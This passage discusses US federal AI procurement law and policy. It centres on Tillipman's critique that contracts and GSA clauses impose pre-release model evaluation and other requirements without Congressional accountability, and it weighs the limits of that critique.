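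The government can also use contracts to get things it has promised not to require. Tillipman's *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) notes that a recent executive order describes the evaluation of advanced models before release as voluntary, but that federal procurement can impose it anyway. People who want such evaluations may welcome this, but the objection is that nobody has to defend the requirement in Congress.

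Tillipman mainly criticizes the lack of accountability. Federal officials negotiate these agreements with one company at a time, and the public often can't read the result. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days because of a public backlash, not a formal review. The agreements bind only the companies that sign them. The government is also usually the first to interpret its own limits, and a vendor that disagrees normally has to keep working and seek money afterwards. Under agreements outside the FAR, the vendor may not even have the right to seek money unless it negotiated for it.

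Palantir separately told GSA that the agency had no independent legal authority to make a government-wide rule, but GSA went ahead anyway.

Contract rules can also change with each administration, though OMB's minimum safety practices for risky AI survived the change of president in 2025 in a similar form. The neutrality requirement may not last as long, because it rests on an executive order that the next president could revoke in a day. Laws are harder to change but not fixed, as the EU's postponement shows.

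The third objection is that GSA's protections don't extend to private buyers. A private insurer that buys the same claims reader as the benefits agency doesn't get them, and neither do its customers. A UN report found that states, too, largely buy AI without adequate safeguards. In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells responds to that finding by calling for much more decisive legislation.

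Existing law can even limit what a public buyer learns about an AI system. An article in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argues that the FAR's rules for commercial products make it hard for agencies to find out how a vendor trained its model. This matters when an agency uses AI to help write regulations, because a court may later ask whether improper factors influenced the decision.

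There doesn't seem to be a published reply to Tillipman's argument as a whole, but her own work may partly answer it. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026), she credits even the March draft with addressing real gaps, including weak rights to test systems and to leave a vendor, but she objects to combining these protections with politically driven conditions and tight control over vendors.

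Her criticism is therefore strongest where a contract determines what the state may do to people, as with surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is much weaker where a buyer is protecting itself and the people it serves from a faulty product. An agency doesn't need Congress's permission to ask for a log or a test, which any competent buyer would request.
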